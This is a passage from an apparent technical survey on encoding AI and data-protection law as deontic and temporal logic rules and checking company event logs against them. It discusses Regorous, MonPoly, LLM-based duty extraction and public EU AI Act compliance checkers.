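The first rule is the prohibition. The second produces a permission (P) instead of an obligation, and the last line makes it stronger than the first rule. If the police scan faces at a station to find a missing child, and the scan is strictly necessary for that search, both rules apply and the permission defeats the prohibition.

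*r*₂ needs a P because an O would oblige the police to use facial recognition whenever it was strictly necessary. Governatori and colleagues illustrate the same mistake with a road sign that permits U-turns at traffic lights. If the sign were written as a stronger obligation, it would require every driver to turn round. One can also write an exception as a defeater, a rule that blocks another rule's conclusion without supporting any of its own.

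If nobody states which of two conflicting rules is stronger, the logic accepts neither conclusion. In another example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule bars vehicles from a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. Without a priority, an ambulance violates nothing whether it waits at the gate or drives in. They call this weak permission, because it comes only from the absence of a provable prohibition. A strong permission comes from an explicit rule, such as a licence.

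Standard deontic logic can imitate exceptions. Lawniczak split the biometric ban into one rule for uses that are not strictly necessary and another for uses that are, and Isabelle handled both correctly. But the general rule then has to list every exception, and someone must rewrite it whenever legislators add one. The standard and defeasible versions also differ if the log doesn't record whether a use was necessary. Lawniczak's prohibition requires proof that the use was not necessary, so no violation follows. The defeasible prohibition stands until someone proves the exception, which seems closer to what legislators intend when they ban something "unless" it is necessary.

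A rule base must also distinguish exceptions from breaches, which can look the same in a log because in both cases something a rule required did not happen. An exception cancels the duty, while a breach leaves it in place and may create another. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) warns that a common principle for exceptions, that the more specific rule wins, can obscure this distinction. For example, "correct a system that does not conform" is more specific than "systems must conform". A program that applied the principle automatically could conclude that only the duty to correct applies to a faulty system, and so miss the breach, which is why it is better to state each priority by hand.

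### How long a duty lasts

A rule must also specify when the duty is in force and what counts as meeting it. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, by Guido Governatori, classifies obligations on this basis. Suppose that a duty to bring about *o* is in force from event *n* to event *m* of a trace. The trace violates an achievement obligation if *o* holds after none of these events, and a maintenance obligation if *o* fails to hold after even one of them. A punctual obligation is in force at a single event, so the company must meet it at that event.

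Governatori then asks whether an act done before the duty is in force can fulfil it (pre-emptive) and whether the duty remains in force after it is violated (perdurant). The following AI duties fit these types.

| Type | How a trace violates it | AI duty |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | the act is missing at the one event that calls for it | tell a person that a chatbot is an AI at their first exchange (EU) |
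| Achievement, not pre-emptive | no act between the trigger and the deadline | report a critical safety incident within 15 days (California) |
| Achievement, pre-emptive | no act at any time up to the deadline | publish a transparency report by the time a new model is deployed (California) |
| Maintenance | a gap at any moment of the period | keep the logs of a high-risk system for at least six months (EU) |
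| Lasting after violation | the deadline passes, and the duty continues | report an incident after missing the 72-hour deadline (New York) |
| Ending on violation | the deadline passes, and the duty ends | have two people confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it (EU) |

The chatbot duty is only roughly punctual, since a notice shown before the first exchange would also satisfy it. The choice among the other categories can affect whether a company is found to have complied. A developer can't report an incident before it happens, but it can publish a transparency report weeks before a release. If a company loses its logs on day 90 and restores them from a backup on day 95, it has met an achievement obligation to have the logs but broken a maintenance obligation to keep them.

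Late reports need the most care. Suppose a developer in New York has 72 hours to report an incident and reports it after 80. It violated the duty at hour 72 but still owed the report for the next eight hours. If the rule ends the duty at hour 72, a program can't distinguish this developer from one that never reports. Duties normally seem to continue after a missed deadline. Governatori formalised the complaints section of an Australian telecommunications code and found 90 distinct achievement obligations, of which only five ended on violation. The section also had 11 maintenance obligations and five punctual ones.

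A duty to report may also arise twice. *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen) defines each obligation by what must hold, a condition that starts the duty and a condition that ends it. The starting and ending conditions can be events instead of clock times, which suits duties such as "before release". But a starting condition that occurs again while the duty is in force has no effect. A developer with one incident on Monday and another on Tuesday could then meet both duties with a single report on Wednesday. To prevent this, each incident needs its own trace or an identifier in the rule.

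### What the AI Act experiments covered

Lawniczak and Benzmüller read the AI Act several times, looking for the kinds of statement that a logic would have to express. Besides obligations, prohibitions and permissions, they found:

- duties that follow a breach, as in Article 20;
- duties that belong to a particular agent, such as a provider or an importer;
- conditions about what an agent believes;
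- conditions about time, such as "before placing a high-risk AI system on the market";
- exceptions, as in Article 5;
- vague terms, such as "strictly necessary".

One sentence often combines several of these. Under Article 36, if an authority concludes that a certification body no longer meets its requirements, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation. The body's failure creates a duty for the authority, and that duty depends on what the authority believes and on a change in the body's compliance over time.

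The experiments in Isabelle cover only part of this list. Plain duties worked in both standard and dyadic logic, and the selected duties that follow a breach ran in dyadic logic, with the weakness described above. Agents were harder to handle. Lawniczak and Benzmüller first tried a logic that combines an operator for "agent *a* sees to it that *p*" with operators for the past and the future. Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms, but Nitpick found no model. The logic requires every moment to have a later one and does not allow time to run in a circle, so all its models are infinite, and Nitpick can build only finite ones. When Lawniczak relaxed the ban on circles, Nitpick found a model with one world, but four of the logic's own principles failed in it. This obstacle comes from the tool rather than the law. A program that checks a finished log does not have to construct a world, because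 the log supplies one.

They then added agents to dyadic logic in two ways. In one version, each type of agent has its own obligation operator. This version handled duties that follow a breach, and Nitpick found models with up to two worlds. But its rules could only apply to providers or importers in general, not to subgroups such as providers of high-risk systems. In the other version, the operator takes an agent as an input, so a rule can apply to any subgroup. Here Nitpick found models with only one world and timed out on the duties that follow a breach. Those duties need at least two worlds, the actual one in which someone breaks the original duty and another in which they don't.

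Belief, time, vagueness and logics designed for exceptions are left for later work. All the test cases were small situations written by hand with a few facts each. The experiments therefore show that some articles of the Act can be expressed in a formal logic, but they don't yet test the deadlines that logs are most useful for checking.

### "Must not", "need not" and "has reason to consider"

The Article 20 puzzle depends on its third line, which is not in the Act. In that line, Lawniczak and Benzmüller write that if a system complies, the provider "must not take any corrective actions". They concede in a footnote that "need not" might be more appropriate, but leave the difference for future research.

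"Need not" means only that a provider with a conforming system has no duty to correct it, or *c* → ¬O(*k*). The system in the example does not conform, so this line has no effect, and the contradiction disappears even in standard deontic logic. "Need not" is also the better reading of the law. Nothing in Article 20 forbids a provider to improve a system that already conforms, and a program with the "must not" rule would report a violation whenever a provider did so. A prohibition is more plausible in Lawniczak's other example, where the provider would be falsely telling the authorities that a conforming system does not conform.

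Even with "need not", standard logic does not represent Article 20 quite correctly. It combines the duty to conform and the duty to correct into one, O(*c* and *k*), so in an ideal world the provider sells a conforming system and corrects it anyway. Dyadic and defeasible logic are still useful, but this example makes the case for them look stronger than it is.

The second line of the puzzle also departs from the Act. It makes the duty to correct depend on whether the system conforms. Under Article 20 the duty depends on whether the provider considers, or has reason to consider, that it does not. As Lawniczak and Benzmüller point out, a belief can be wrong, so the two conditions can come apart:

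- A recruitment filter has a hidden defect that no test has revealed. The provider has breached its duty to sell a conforming system, but it does not yet have a duty to correct the defect.
- A faulty test suggests that a sound filter discriminates against older applicants. The provider has breached nothing, but it has reason to think that the filter does not conform, so it must act.

In the second case the duty to correct arises without any breach. Article 20 is therefore not always a contrary-to-duty obligation, and a compensation chain that waits for an actual breach would miss it. A better rule starts from the evidence:

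reason_to_consider(*p*, *s*) ⇒O correct(*p*, *s*)

Here *p* is the provider and *s* the system. Lawniczak and Benzmüller suggest epistemic logic, which has operators for what agents know and believe. A knowledge operator would be wrong here because people can only know what is true. A belief operator would fit "considers", but not "has reason to consider". A provider that ignores a failed test may believe that its system is fine, but the Act still requires it to take action. A log may show that the failed test reached the compliance team on 3 May, but it can't show what the provider believed. Someone then has to judge whether the test was reason enough.

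Vague terms need a similar judgement. Lawniczak and Benzmüller propose handling them with fuzzy logic, which gives a statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A court could not use a score of 0.7 for "strictly necessary" to decide whether the police broke the law unless someone also decided how high the score had to be.

The table matches each feature to a logic and gives the result of the experiments on the AI Act.

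| Feature | Example | Logic | Result in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain duty, prohibition or permission | no subliminal manipulation (Article 5) | standard deontic logic | worked |
| Duty after a breach | correct a faulty system (Article 20) | dyadic deontic logic, or separate rules or chains in defeasible deontic logic | standard logic failed; dyadic logic ran but kept a conflict; defeasible logic not tried |
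| Exception | biometric identification when strictly necessary (Article 5) | defeasible deontic logic | not tried; a workaround in standard logic worked |
| Duty of a particular agent | importers must verify conformity (Article 23) | logic of agency | no finite model; two substitutes worked in part |
| Belief or evidence | "has reason to consider" (Article 20) | epistemic logic, or a predicate for the evidence | not tried |
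| Deadline or order of events | incident report within 72 hours (New York) | temporal logic, with Governatori's types of obligation | not tried on deadlines |
| Vague term | "strictly necessary" (Article 5) | fuzzy logic, or a human judgement | not tried |

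## Getting from legal text to rules that match it

A rule can be free of logical errors and still differ from the law it comes from. A checker will apply such a rule without reporting an error, so the people who write the rules have to find any differences first. They usually split the text into single duties, define each predicate, record which clause each rule comes from, and test the rules on small cases where lawyers have agreed on the answers.

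### From one sentence to tested rules

Article 61 of the EU AI Act protects people who take part in real-world tests of high-risk AI systems. It requires that their informed consent "shall be dated and documented" and that they or their legal representative receive a copy. This one sentence contains three duties. A single rule covering all three would produce the same violation for an undated form as for a missing one, so writing a separate rule for each duty lets the program distinguish the two cases.

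The sentence doesn't name the person who owes these duties. A reader has to infer from the neighbouring article that it is the provider running the test. The sentence also sets no deadline for the copy, so, as with the GDPR's storage rule, no finite log could show that a provider had broken this duty unless the rule's author adds a time limit.

The next step is to define the vocabulary. The predicate "documented" could mean that a signed form exists, that someone has scanned it, or that a database field contains "yes". Whoever writes the rule should choose one meaning and record it. Shared vocabularies save each team some of this work. *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act’s Risk Management and Documentation* (Golpayegani, 2025) presents two for the AI Act. AIRO is an ontology, a formal list of concepts and relations, for AI systems and their risks. VAIR adds more specific terms to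 it. Both help with tasks such as deciding whether a use is high-risk or producing risk documentation. They mainly describe systems, so a log checker would probably still need its own terms for events such as "copy handed over".

Each rule also needs a link to the clause it came from. LegalRuleML, an XML standard for exchanging legal rules between programs, lets an author attach the source text to a rule and state which rules override it. Such links save work when the law changes. After the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, a team with links could list every rule that came from the affected articles instead of rereading its whole rule base.

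Finally, the rules need test cases. For Article 61, these might be:

| Case | Agreed answer |
|---|---|
| The form is dated and on file, and the participant has a copy | all three duties satisfied |
| The form is on file and the participant has a copy, but neither has a date | duty to date violated |
| The participant is 15, and a parent acting as legal representative has the copy | all three duties satisfied |
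| An adult participant's sister has the only copy | duty to hand over a copy violated |
| The participant receives a copy eight months after the test | open until someone sets a deadline |

Ideally, the person who writes the answers hasn't seen the rules, because rule authors tend to test the situations they already had in mind.

*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* proposes that a lawyer and a technical expert do all this together, as in pair programming. They first agree on the vocabulary and then on the rules, and the lawyer judges whether each rule is an acceptable reading of the law. A tool then checks whether a program could enforce the rules on a running system, which is the only automatic step. If the rules can't be enforced, the two revise their work and try again.

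### One wrong predicate

The rule on deleted data, which Arfelt and colleagues word differently in their main text and their table of formulas, shows how small an encoding error can be. With *d* for an item of data, and "once" meaning "now or at some earlier time", the two versions are in simplified form:

- main text: use(*d*) → not once deletion_requested(*d*)
- table: use(*d*) → not once deleted(*d*)

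The following invented log contains three uses of data, and the two versions agree on only one of them.

| Date | Event | Main text | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | a customer requests deletion of a phone number | | |
| 3 March | an employee looks up the number to check for an unpaid bill | violated | satisfied |
| 4 March | the company deletes the number | | |
| 9 March | a call centre rings the number from an old copy | violated | violated |
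| 10 March | the company deletes an old address that nobody asked it to delete | | |
| 12 March | the mailing system prints a label with that address | satisfied | violated |

Each version flags a use that the other does not. The version in the main text flags the use on 3 March, although the company still had most of its 30 days to delete the number, and misses the use on 12 March.

The table has the version that Arfelt and colleagues intended, since the sentence that introduces the formula in the main text is about processing *deleted* data. Their case study also seems to have used the table's version. Its one violation of this rule was the last payment on a completed grant application, where completion counted as deletion. The applicant had presumably never withdrawn, so the log contained no deletion request, and the version in the main text would have found no violation.

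This was a slip, unlike the harder cases where a clause has two defensible readings. A single test case with a use between the request and the deletion would have caught it.

### Errors that legal experts missed

Such errors can go unnoticed even when lawyers are involved. DAPRECO, the most comprehensive formal version of the GDPR, contains 966 formulas, and legal experts validated a small part of them. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* translated the formulas into the temporal logic that Arfelt and colleagues used, and then examined Article 7(1), which DAPRECO's makers had used to illustrate their validation method. Under this article, a company that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person consented.

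In the translated formula, the duty arises only if the user consents and the company uses the data at the same moment. If a user consents on Monday and the company uses the data on Tuesday, the company does not have to demonstrate anything. Putting "once" in front of the consent predicate corrects this. The formula also links the use of data to a purpose and the purpose to a consent, whereas the article links the use directly to the consent.

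The researchers found similar problems in the other articles they examined, including unused variables and predicates with unclear meanings. They suggest that the experts missed these errors because nobody had documented what the predicates meant, so the experts could not check them together with the rules, and because the notation's handling of time was too complex to use properly.

The translation might have introduced some of the errors. DAPRECO's notation had no complete formal semantics, so the researchers reconstructed one from descriptions in earlier papers. No lawyer took part in their case study either, so the corrected rules still need the legal check that their method requires.

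### Extracting duties with a language model

Writing hundreds of rules by hand is slow, and researchers have long tried to automate the first steps. Two studies from the University of Bologna do so with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in EU Regulation?*, applied it to the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching the AI Act... with AI*, concentrated on the AI Act. Both studies use the same four stages:

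1. A keyword search picks out sentences with words such as "shall", "must" and "have to".
2. The model separates duties from other statements. "The Board shall be composed of one representative per Member State", for example, sets up a body and tells nobody to do anything.
3. The model breaks each duty into who owes it, what they must do and to what, by which standard or method, under which conditions, and for whose benefit. It also notes whether it took each answer from the sentence, the surrounding text, a cited provision or its own background knowledge.
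4. A program links the results in a graph, in which a user can look up, say, all the duties of a provider.

Given the sentence from Article 61, the model treated dating and documenting the consent as one duty. It named "the provider or its legal representative" as the party with this duty and marked that answer as background knowledge.

The search found 729 sentences in the whole AI Act. The model classified 603 of them as obligations, 31 as prohibitions and most of the rest as statements that create a status or a body. The European Commission has the most duties, 136 according to the 2026 study's abstract and 146 according to one of its tables. A company checking its own log would therefore have to discard a large part of the output.

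To measure accuracy, Dal Pont and colleagues drew 30 sentences at random from each law. Two legal experts marked each of the model's answers as right or wrong.

| What the model had to identify | AI Act | Digital Services Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of statement | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Who owes the duty | over 99% | 95% | 74% |
| Required act | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| Standard, time or method | 89% | 74% | 61% |
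| Conditions | 89% | 74% | 45% |

These samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for conditions in the GDPR runs from 29% to 62%. The AI Act also did better partly because the researchers had developed their prompts on it and taken most of the examples from it. The same prompts might produce results closer to the GDPR column when used on the laws of California or New York.

Mistakes about conditions are especially harmful when checking a log because a condition determines when a duty applies. For example, California's duty to publish a changed safety framework applies only to material changes. If the model drops that condition, the program will report a violation whenever a developer fixes a typo without republishing. If the model adds a condition that isn't in the law, the program will miss real violations. Mistakes also carry over between stages, so if the model mistakes a definition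 for a duty, the third stage will assign that duty to someone.

Even a perfect result would need more work before a program could run it as a rule. The stages have no separate place for deadlines or for the "and" and "or" that connect parts of a duty, and they leave out duties that follow a breach. Someone would have to add New York's 72-hour limit and the structure of Article 20 by hand.

In the 2026 study, Llama 3.3 correctly identified the kind of statement in 93% of 60 sentences from the AI Act. The same model scored 86% in the earlier study, which counted every disagreement between the two experts as a mistake by the model. In the 2026 study, another expert settled the disagreements. Galli and colleagues chose an open model so that others could repeat the work, and they expect stronger models to do at least as well. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so the figures probably understate what the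 best current models can do.

### How often the experts agreed

Better models will not remove every error of this kind, because many of the recorded errors were disagreements between the two experts. Dal Pont and colleagues also report how often the experts gave the same mark. For the kind of statement, this rate equals the accuracy for both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, so the experts never both marked the same sentence as wrong. For conditions in the GDPR, both experts marked the answer as right in 45% of cases and as wrong in about 3%. They disagreed in the other 52%, so nearly all the recorded errors were disagreements. Dal Pont and colleagues attribute this partly to their own definitions, which left too much room for interpretation.

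Galli and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' alpha was 0.29 for the kind of statement and −0.02 for the required act. Galli and colleagues interpret the negative values as systematic disagreement.

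That interpretation is doubtful, because alpha can be close to zero when almost all the marks are the same. Suppose two experts check 30 answers. They both mark 28 as right and disagree on the other two, or 6.7% of the answers. Only 2 of their 60 marks are "wrong", so the disagreement expected by chance is about 6.6%. Alpha is then −0.02, although the experts agreed on 93% of the answers. The model was right about the required act in over 99% of cases, so the experts who checked its answers probably agreed almost all the time.

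In both studies, the experts assessed answers they were given. Two people who each write rules from the legal text alone would probably agree less often than these experts did, because they must also decide where to split a sentence, which predicates to use and what to treat as an exception.

### From the general law to one system

A rule that stays close to the law uses general terms such as "consent", but a company's log contains entries such as "box 4 ticked". Researchers at ETH Zurich keep one general version of the law and add a short file for each system, an approach they call refinement. This avoids rewriting the law for each system, which would require lawyers to check every version. Their language, Lex, follows the structure of the legal text, so each rule sits under its article and paragraph.

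Degelo (2025), in *Refinement of Legal Specifications in the Lex Programming Language*, a master's thesis, demonstrates this on Article 13 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive. The article bans marketing by email, fax or automated call without prior consent, with an exception for sellers who advertise similar products to existing customers. The general Lex file has a predicate for consent but does not specify how a system records it. A second file adapts the rules to Pretix, an open-source ticket shop:

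- Consent exists if the user has given it and has not withdrawn it since.
- Pretix never sends faxes or makes automated calls.
- Marketing emails also require that a person is over 18, which is stricter than the directive.

The compiler allows the second file to make a duty stricter but never weaker. A log that satisfies the refined rules also satisfies the general rules when translated back into the general terms. For frontier AI, lawyers could check one general version of SB 53, and each developer could then define "model deployed" in terms of its own release system.

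This guarantee depends on the second file being true. If Pretix later connected to a fax service, the program would still treat faxes as impossible and never report one. Degelo also concedes that Lex cannot ensure that the general file captures the meaning of the law, or that a refinement preserves that meaning.

The Pretix example contains an error of this kind. The predicate for an email lists the recipient first and the sender second, while the predicate for automated communication in general lists the sender first. The rule that connects them keeps the two people in the same order, so the sender and recipient are swapped. The consent condition happens to swap them back, but the age condition doesn't and therefore tests whether the *sender* is over 18. The compiler can't detect this because it treats both as persons. A test case with a 15-year-old recipient and an adult sender would have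 revealed the error.

### What the public compliance checkers do

Many companies will first encounter a coded version of the AI Act in a free online compliance checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 of these tools, including the European Commission's own. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as a model's documentation or benchmark results. None of the inputs in the study is an event log. Most of the tools therefore assess what a user says about a system, with no record of what the system or the company did.

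Tao and colleagues wrote six scenarios, one for each main branch of the Act:

- an employer that uses emotion recognition on its staff, which the Act prohibits;
- a provider of software that screens job applications, which is high-risk;
- an online shop with a chatbot, which has transparency duties;
- a company that offers a general-purpose model;
- a company that uses a spam filter, which carries minimal risk;
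- a developer of a model purely for research, which is outside the Act.

They ran all six through the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports.

The tools were better at naming a risk category than at explaining what to do about it. Ten of the 12 tools cover the articles on prohibited and high-risk uses, but only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, logging and human oversight. Only four of the eight questionnaires include the user's role in their reports, although providers and deployers have different duties. The reports used words such as "must" and "need" in 220 sentences, but 168 of those did not give the user a step to carry out. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some of this caution is appropriate because the answer can depend on facts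 that the tool doesn't have, but the reports often didn't list the missing facts.

Some of the tools also contain clear encoding errors. The TÜV Risk Navigator immediately classifies a system as prohibited if the user selects "real-time biometric identification". Since the ban covers only law enforcement use in public places, a private company may have to give a false answer to continue. Another questionnaire avoids this problem by including these conditions in the question.

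Another weakness of the chatbots is that their answers can change. Given the same prompt, one chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The second answer was correct, but a user could presumably also persuade a chatbot to abandon a correct answer.

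Tao and colleagues found that none of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent before drawing a legal conclusion, so users can easily lead the tools to a wrong result. Their study doesn't measure how often the tools are wrong, because they did not determine the correct legal result for every report. A log checker can be misled in the same way, because someone has to tell it whether the company is a provider and whether the system is high-risk before it can select the right rules.

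## Running the rules against a log

Once a team trusts its rules, it needs a program to check the log against them. Some checkers keep a running list of the duties in force and update it after every event. Others treat each rule as a statement about the whole trace and test whether it is true. Both approaches can check a recorded log quickly, but they handle exceptions, deadlines and data about individual people or models differently.

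### Keeping a running list of duties

Regorous works through a trace one event at a time. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* describes the steps that the program repeats for each event:

1. Add the facts that the event brings about to the facts already known.
2. Pass the known facts to a reasoner for defeasible deontic logic, which works out which duties come into force.
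3. Add these to the duties carried over from the previous event.
4. Mark each duty as fulfilled, violated or pending, and check whether anyone has compensated for a violation.

In the first step, a new fact replaces any old fact that it contradicts. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020), in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, write this as

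*S* ⊕ *E* = (*S* without the opposite of anything in *E*) ∪ *E*

where *S* is the set of known facts and *E* the set of new ones. If *S* contains "complaint received" and "not resolved", and the next event brings "resolved", the new set contains "complaint received" and "resolved".

Governatori tested Regorous on the Australian telecommunications code, which requires a supplier to acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days. A supplier that misses the deadline must still send the acknowledgement. The following trace is invented.

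| Event | Duty to acknowledge |
|---|---|
| Monday: a complaint arrives by email | in force, pending |
| Tuesday: staff forward it to the billing team | pending |
| Wednesday: the deadline passes | violated, still in force |
| Thursday: the supplier sends an acknowledgement | performed late, violation remains on record |

Nobody does anything on Wednesday, so an ordinary log would have no entry for that row. Regorous works with statements that are true or false, not with clock times, so someone would presumably have to add an entry to record that two working days have passed.

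The conditions of a rule can include permissions as well as facts. In one of the paper's examples, a restaurant with permission to sell alcohol must display its licence or else pay a fine:

restaurant, [P] sell_alcohol ⇒ [OM] show_license ⊗ [OAPNP] pay_fine

[OM] marks a maintenance obligation. [OAPNP] marks an achievement obligation that the restaurant can fulfil in advance and that ends on violation. According to the explanation under the rule, however, the restaurant cannot pay the fine before the violation, which would require the code [OANPNP]. Under the rule as printed, if a restaurant paid the fine in January and took down its licence in June, the program would count the violation as compensated.

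### Regorous at a telecoms company and a hospital

The telecoms test ran in May and June 2012, shortly before the code came into effect. The researchers translated the section on complaints by hand, turning its roughly 100 clauses, along with about 120 defined terms, into 176 rules. Of these, 33 only define terms that other rules use. The rules contain 223 different statements, and seven priorities settle conflicts between rules.

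The company that took part had no formal descriptions of its processes, so its experts drew them up with the researchers. Regorous then found several places where existing practice would break the new code. The company already knew about some of these, but others were new to its business analysts, who accepted them as genuine. After correcting the processes and adding some that the code required, the team had six models. Regorous checked five of them in seconds. The largest, with 41 tasks and 12 decision points, took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

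Regorous found real problems that the staff had missed, which is good evidence that the method is useful. But the paper doesn't give the number of problems it found, and nobody searched independently for problems it missed. The test also used process designs, and the paper reports no trial on a log.

That is typical of the field. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* reviews 46 studies up to September 2017. Most check designs, and only a few deal with running or finished processes. Most present a concept and a prototype without involving users from compliance departments.

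A later project applied Regorous to a hospital in Turin that treats some acutely ill patients at home. At full workload, the service sends out six teams in the morning and two in the afternoon. Each team sees four patients on average, which makes about 32 visits a day (Amantea, Robaldo and colleagues, 2022, *Business process modelling in healthcare and compliance management*). The researchers modelled how the hospital admits and visits these patients, and checked the admission process against part of the GDPR.

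The rules, which appear in a shorter account by Amantea, Robaldo and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health*, include:

- ⇒ [OM] ¬Proc: the hospital must not process personal data.
- GiveConsent ⇒ [P] Proc: if the patient consents, it may. This rule is stronger than the prohibition.
- GiveConsent ⇒ [OM] DemonstrateConsent: if the patient consents, the hospital must be able to prove it at any time.

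Other permissions cover contracts and vital interests. Regorous shows green if every path through the process complies, red if a required step is missing, and orange as a warning, for example that the steps may be in the wrong order on some path. The result was green when the researchers marked the step of signing the consent form with both "GiveConsent" and "Proc", and red when they marked it with "Proc" alone.

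These results show that the rules and the priority work as intended, but they provide little evidence of accuracy. The researchers entered the facts by hand and planned to take them from the live service later. Neither paper reports how many patients' records the program checked, how long it took or how often it was wrong.

The 2021 paper also treats withdrawn consent as if the patient had never given it. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. If a patient consents on Monday, a nurse opens the file on Tuesday, and the patient withdraws consent on Wednesday, Tuesday's use remains lawful. A checker that does not account for the order of these events would wrongly report a violation.

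### Evaluating a formula over the whole trace

Rules written in temporal logic can specify the order and timing of events. MonPoly, the program that checked the grant applications against the GDPR, uses metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that rules can contain variables, so one rule can cover every patient or model. "Metric" means that rules can refer to the amount of time between events. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu explain in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* that the program can check events as they arrive or work through a stored log, and that it reports every violation.

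The main operators below are defined as in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel. *I* is a time interval, such as 0 to 7 days, and a rule without an interval sets no time limit.

| Formula | When it is true at the current event |
|---|---|
| once_*I* *p* | *p* is true now or was true at an earlier event, at a distance in time that lies in *I* |
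| eventually_*I* *p* | *p* is true now or at a later event, at a distance that lies in *I* |
| *p* since_*I* *q* | *q* was true at some event up to now, at a distance that lies in *I*, and *p* has been true at every event after it, including the current one |
| *p* until_*I* *q* | *q* is true now or at a later event, at a distance that lies in *I*, and *p* is true at every event before it, starting with the current one |
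| always *p* | *p* is true now and at every later event |

"Since" solves the problem of withdrawn consent. For a patient *x*, the rule is

always (use(*x*) → (¬withdrawn(*x*) since consent(*x*)))

On Tuesday the patient has consented and has not withdrawn consent, so the nurse may open the file. On Thursday the condition in brackets is false because the patient withdrew consent on Wednesday, so the program reports any use that relies on consent.

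Lima and colleagues use a longer example about a company in which a manager must approve a file before an author publishes it. The approval must be at most seven days old and must come from someone who was the author's manager at the time:

publish(*a*, *f*) → once_[0,7] (for some *m*: (¬ended(*m*, *a*) since started(*m*, *a*)) and approve(*m*, *f*))

| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mallory becomes Alice's manager; Merlin becomes Bob's and Charlie's |
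| 0 | Mallory approves file 152 |
| 4 | Merlin approves file 163 and stops managing Charlie; Alice publishes file 160 |
| 10 | Merlin approves file 187; Bob, Alice and Charlie each publish file 163; Charlie publishes file 152 |

Only one of the five publications complies. Bob published file 163 six days after his manager approved it. Alice published the same file, but Merlin was never her manager. Nobody had approved file 160. For file 152, Charlie had only a ten-day-old approval from someone else's manager.

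Charlie's publication of file 163 is a closer case. Merlin approved the file on the day the two stopped working together, and the log records both facts in a single entry. At that entry "not ended" is already false, so the approval doesn't count. If the log had placed the approval in a separate entry just before, with the same date, Charlie would have complied. An auditor who saw only the verdict would probably not guess that it depended on how the log grouped the two facts. Lima and colleagues therefore built WhyMon, a monitor that gives each verdict with a proof showing which events the verdict depends on.

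MonPoly also accepts only formulas in which each part produces a finite list of matches. "Everyone who approved file 163" is a finite list, but "everyone who did not" could include any name. Rule authors can often avoid the problem by adding a condition, such as "every manager who did not".

Deadlines require operators that refer to the future. A duty to report an incident *i* within 72 hours becomes

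always (incident(*i*) → eventually_[0,72 h] report(*i*))

The program can mark the duty as satisfied as soon as a report appears, but it can report a violation only after the 72 hours have passed.

Declare hides such formulas behind ready-made templates. Its "response" template requires that B follow A at some point, or always (A → eventually B). "Precedence" requires that A come before B, or always (B → once A). An analyst picks a template and fills in the events without having to learn the logic. Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti (2015), in *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models*, add conditions on data and time. With these, California's duty to publish a changed safety framework could look like this:

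- The activation, the event that starts the duty, is "framework changed", with the condition that the change is material.
- The target, the event that fulfils it, is "framework published", with the condition that the version is the same.
- The time limit is 30 days.

The algorithm for "response" resembles the running list in Regorous. When a material change occurs, the program adds it to a list of pending events. When a publication occurs, the program marks as fulfilled any pending changes with the same version number and a date within the previous 30 days. For "precedence", it reads the trace backwards and does the same.

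At the end of the trace, the program marks every pending duty as a violation. This is correct if the case is closed. But if an auditor exports the log ten days after a material change, the developer still has 20 days to publish, and the program would already report a violation. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the last task in a process always ends every deadline. For a log that is still growing, a checker should return "undetermined" for any pending duty whose deadline falls after the last entry.

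### Can temporal logic express permissions?

Guido Governatori, who developed Regorous, argues that temporal logic is the wrong tool for legal rules. His example, Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, is a fictional privacy act with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. If someone collects it illegally but destroys it before looking at it, this excuses the collection.
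3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information at noon, and destroys the personal information unread an hour later. Section 2 excuses the collection of personal information but does not make it permitted, so the company has no right to collect the medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

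He then translates the act into linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of MonPoly's logic without variables or time limits. If "forbidden" means "never happens", and "permitted" means "not forbidden", then "permitted" has to mean "happens at some time". His formulas therefore include:

- if there is a court order, someone will at some time collect personal information;
- if nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information.

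In the example there is no court order, so the first formula has no effect. The second also has no effect, because the company did collect personal information. All the formulas are true, and the program reports that the company is compliant.

In *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) reply that the translation is at fault. Permission to collect information does not imply that anyone will collect it. They describe which runs comply, without using a formula for "permitted". *C* stands for a court order, *A* for collecting personal information, *B* for destroying it and *D* for collecting medical information.

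| Type of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | always (*C* or (¬*A* and ¬*D*)) |
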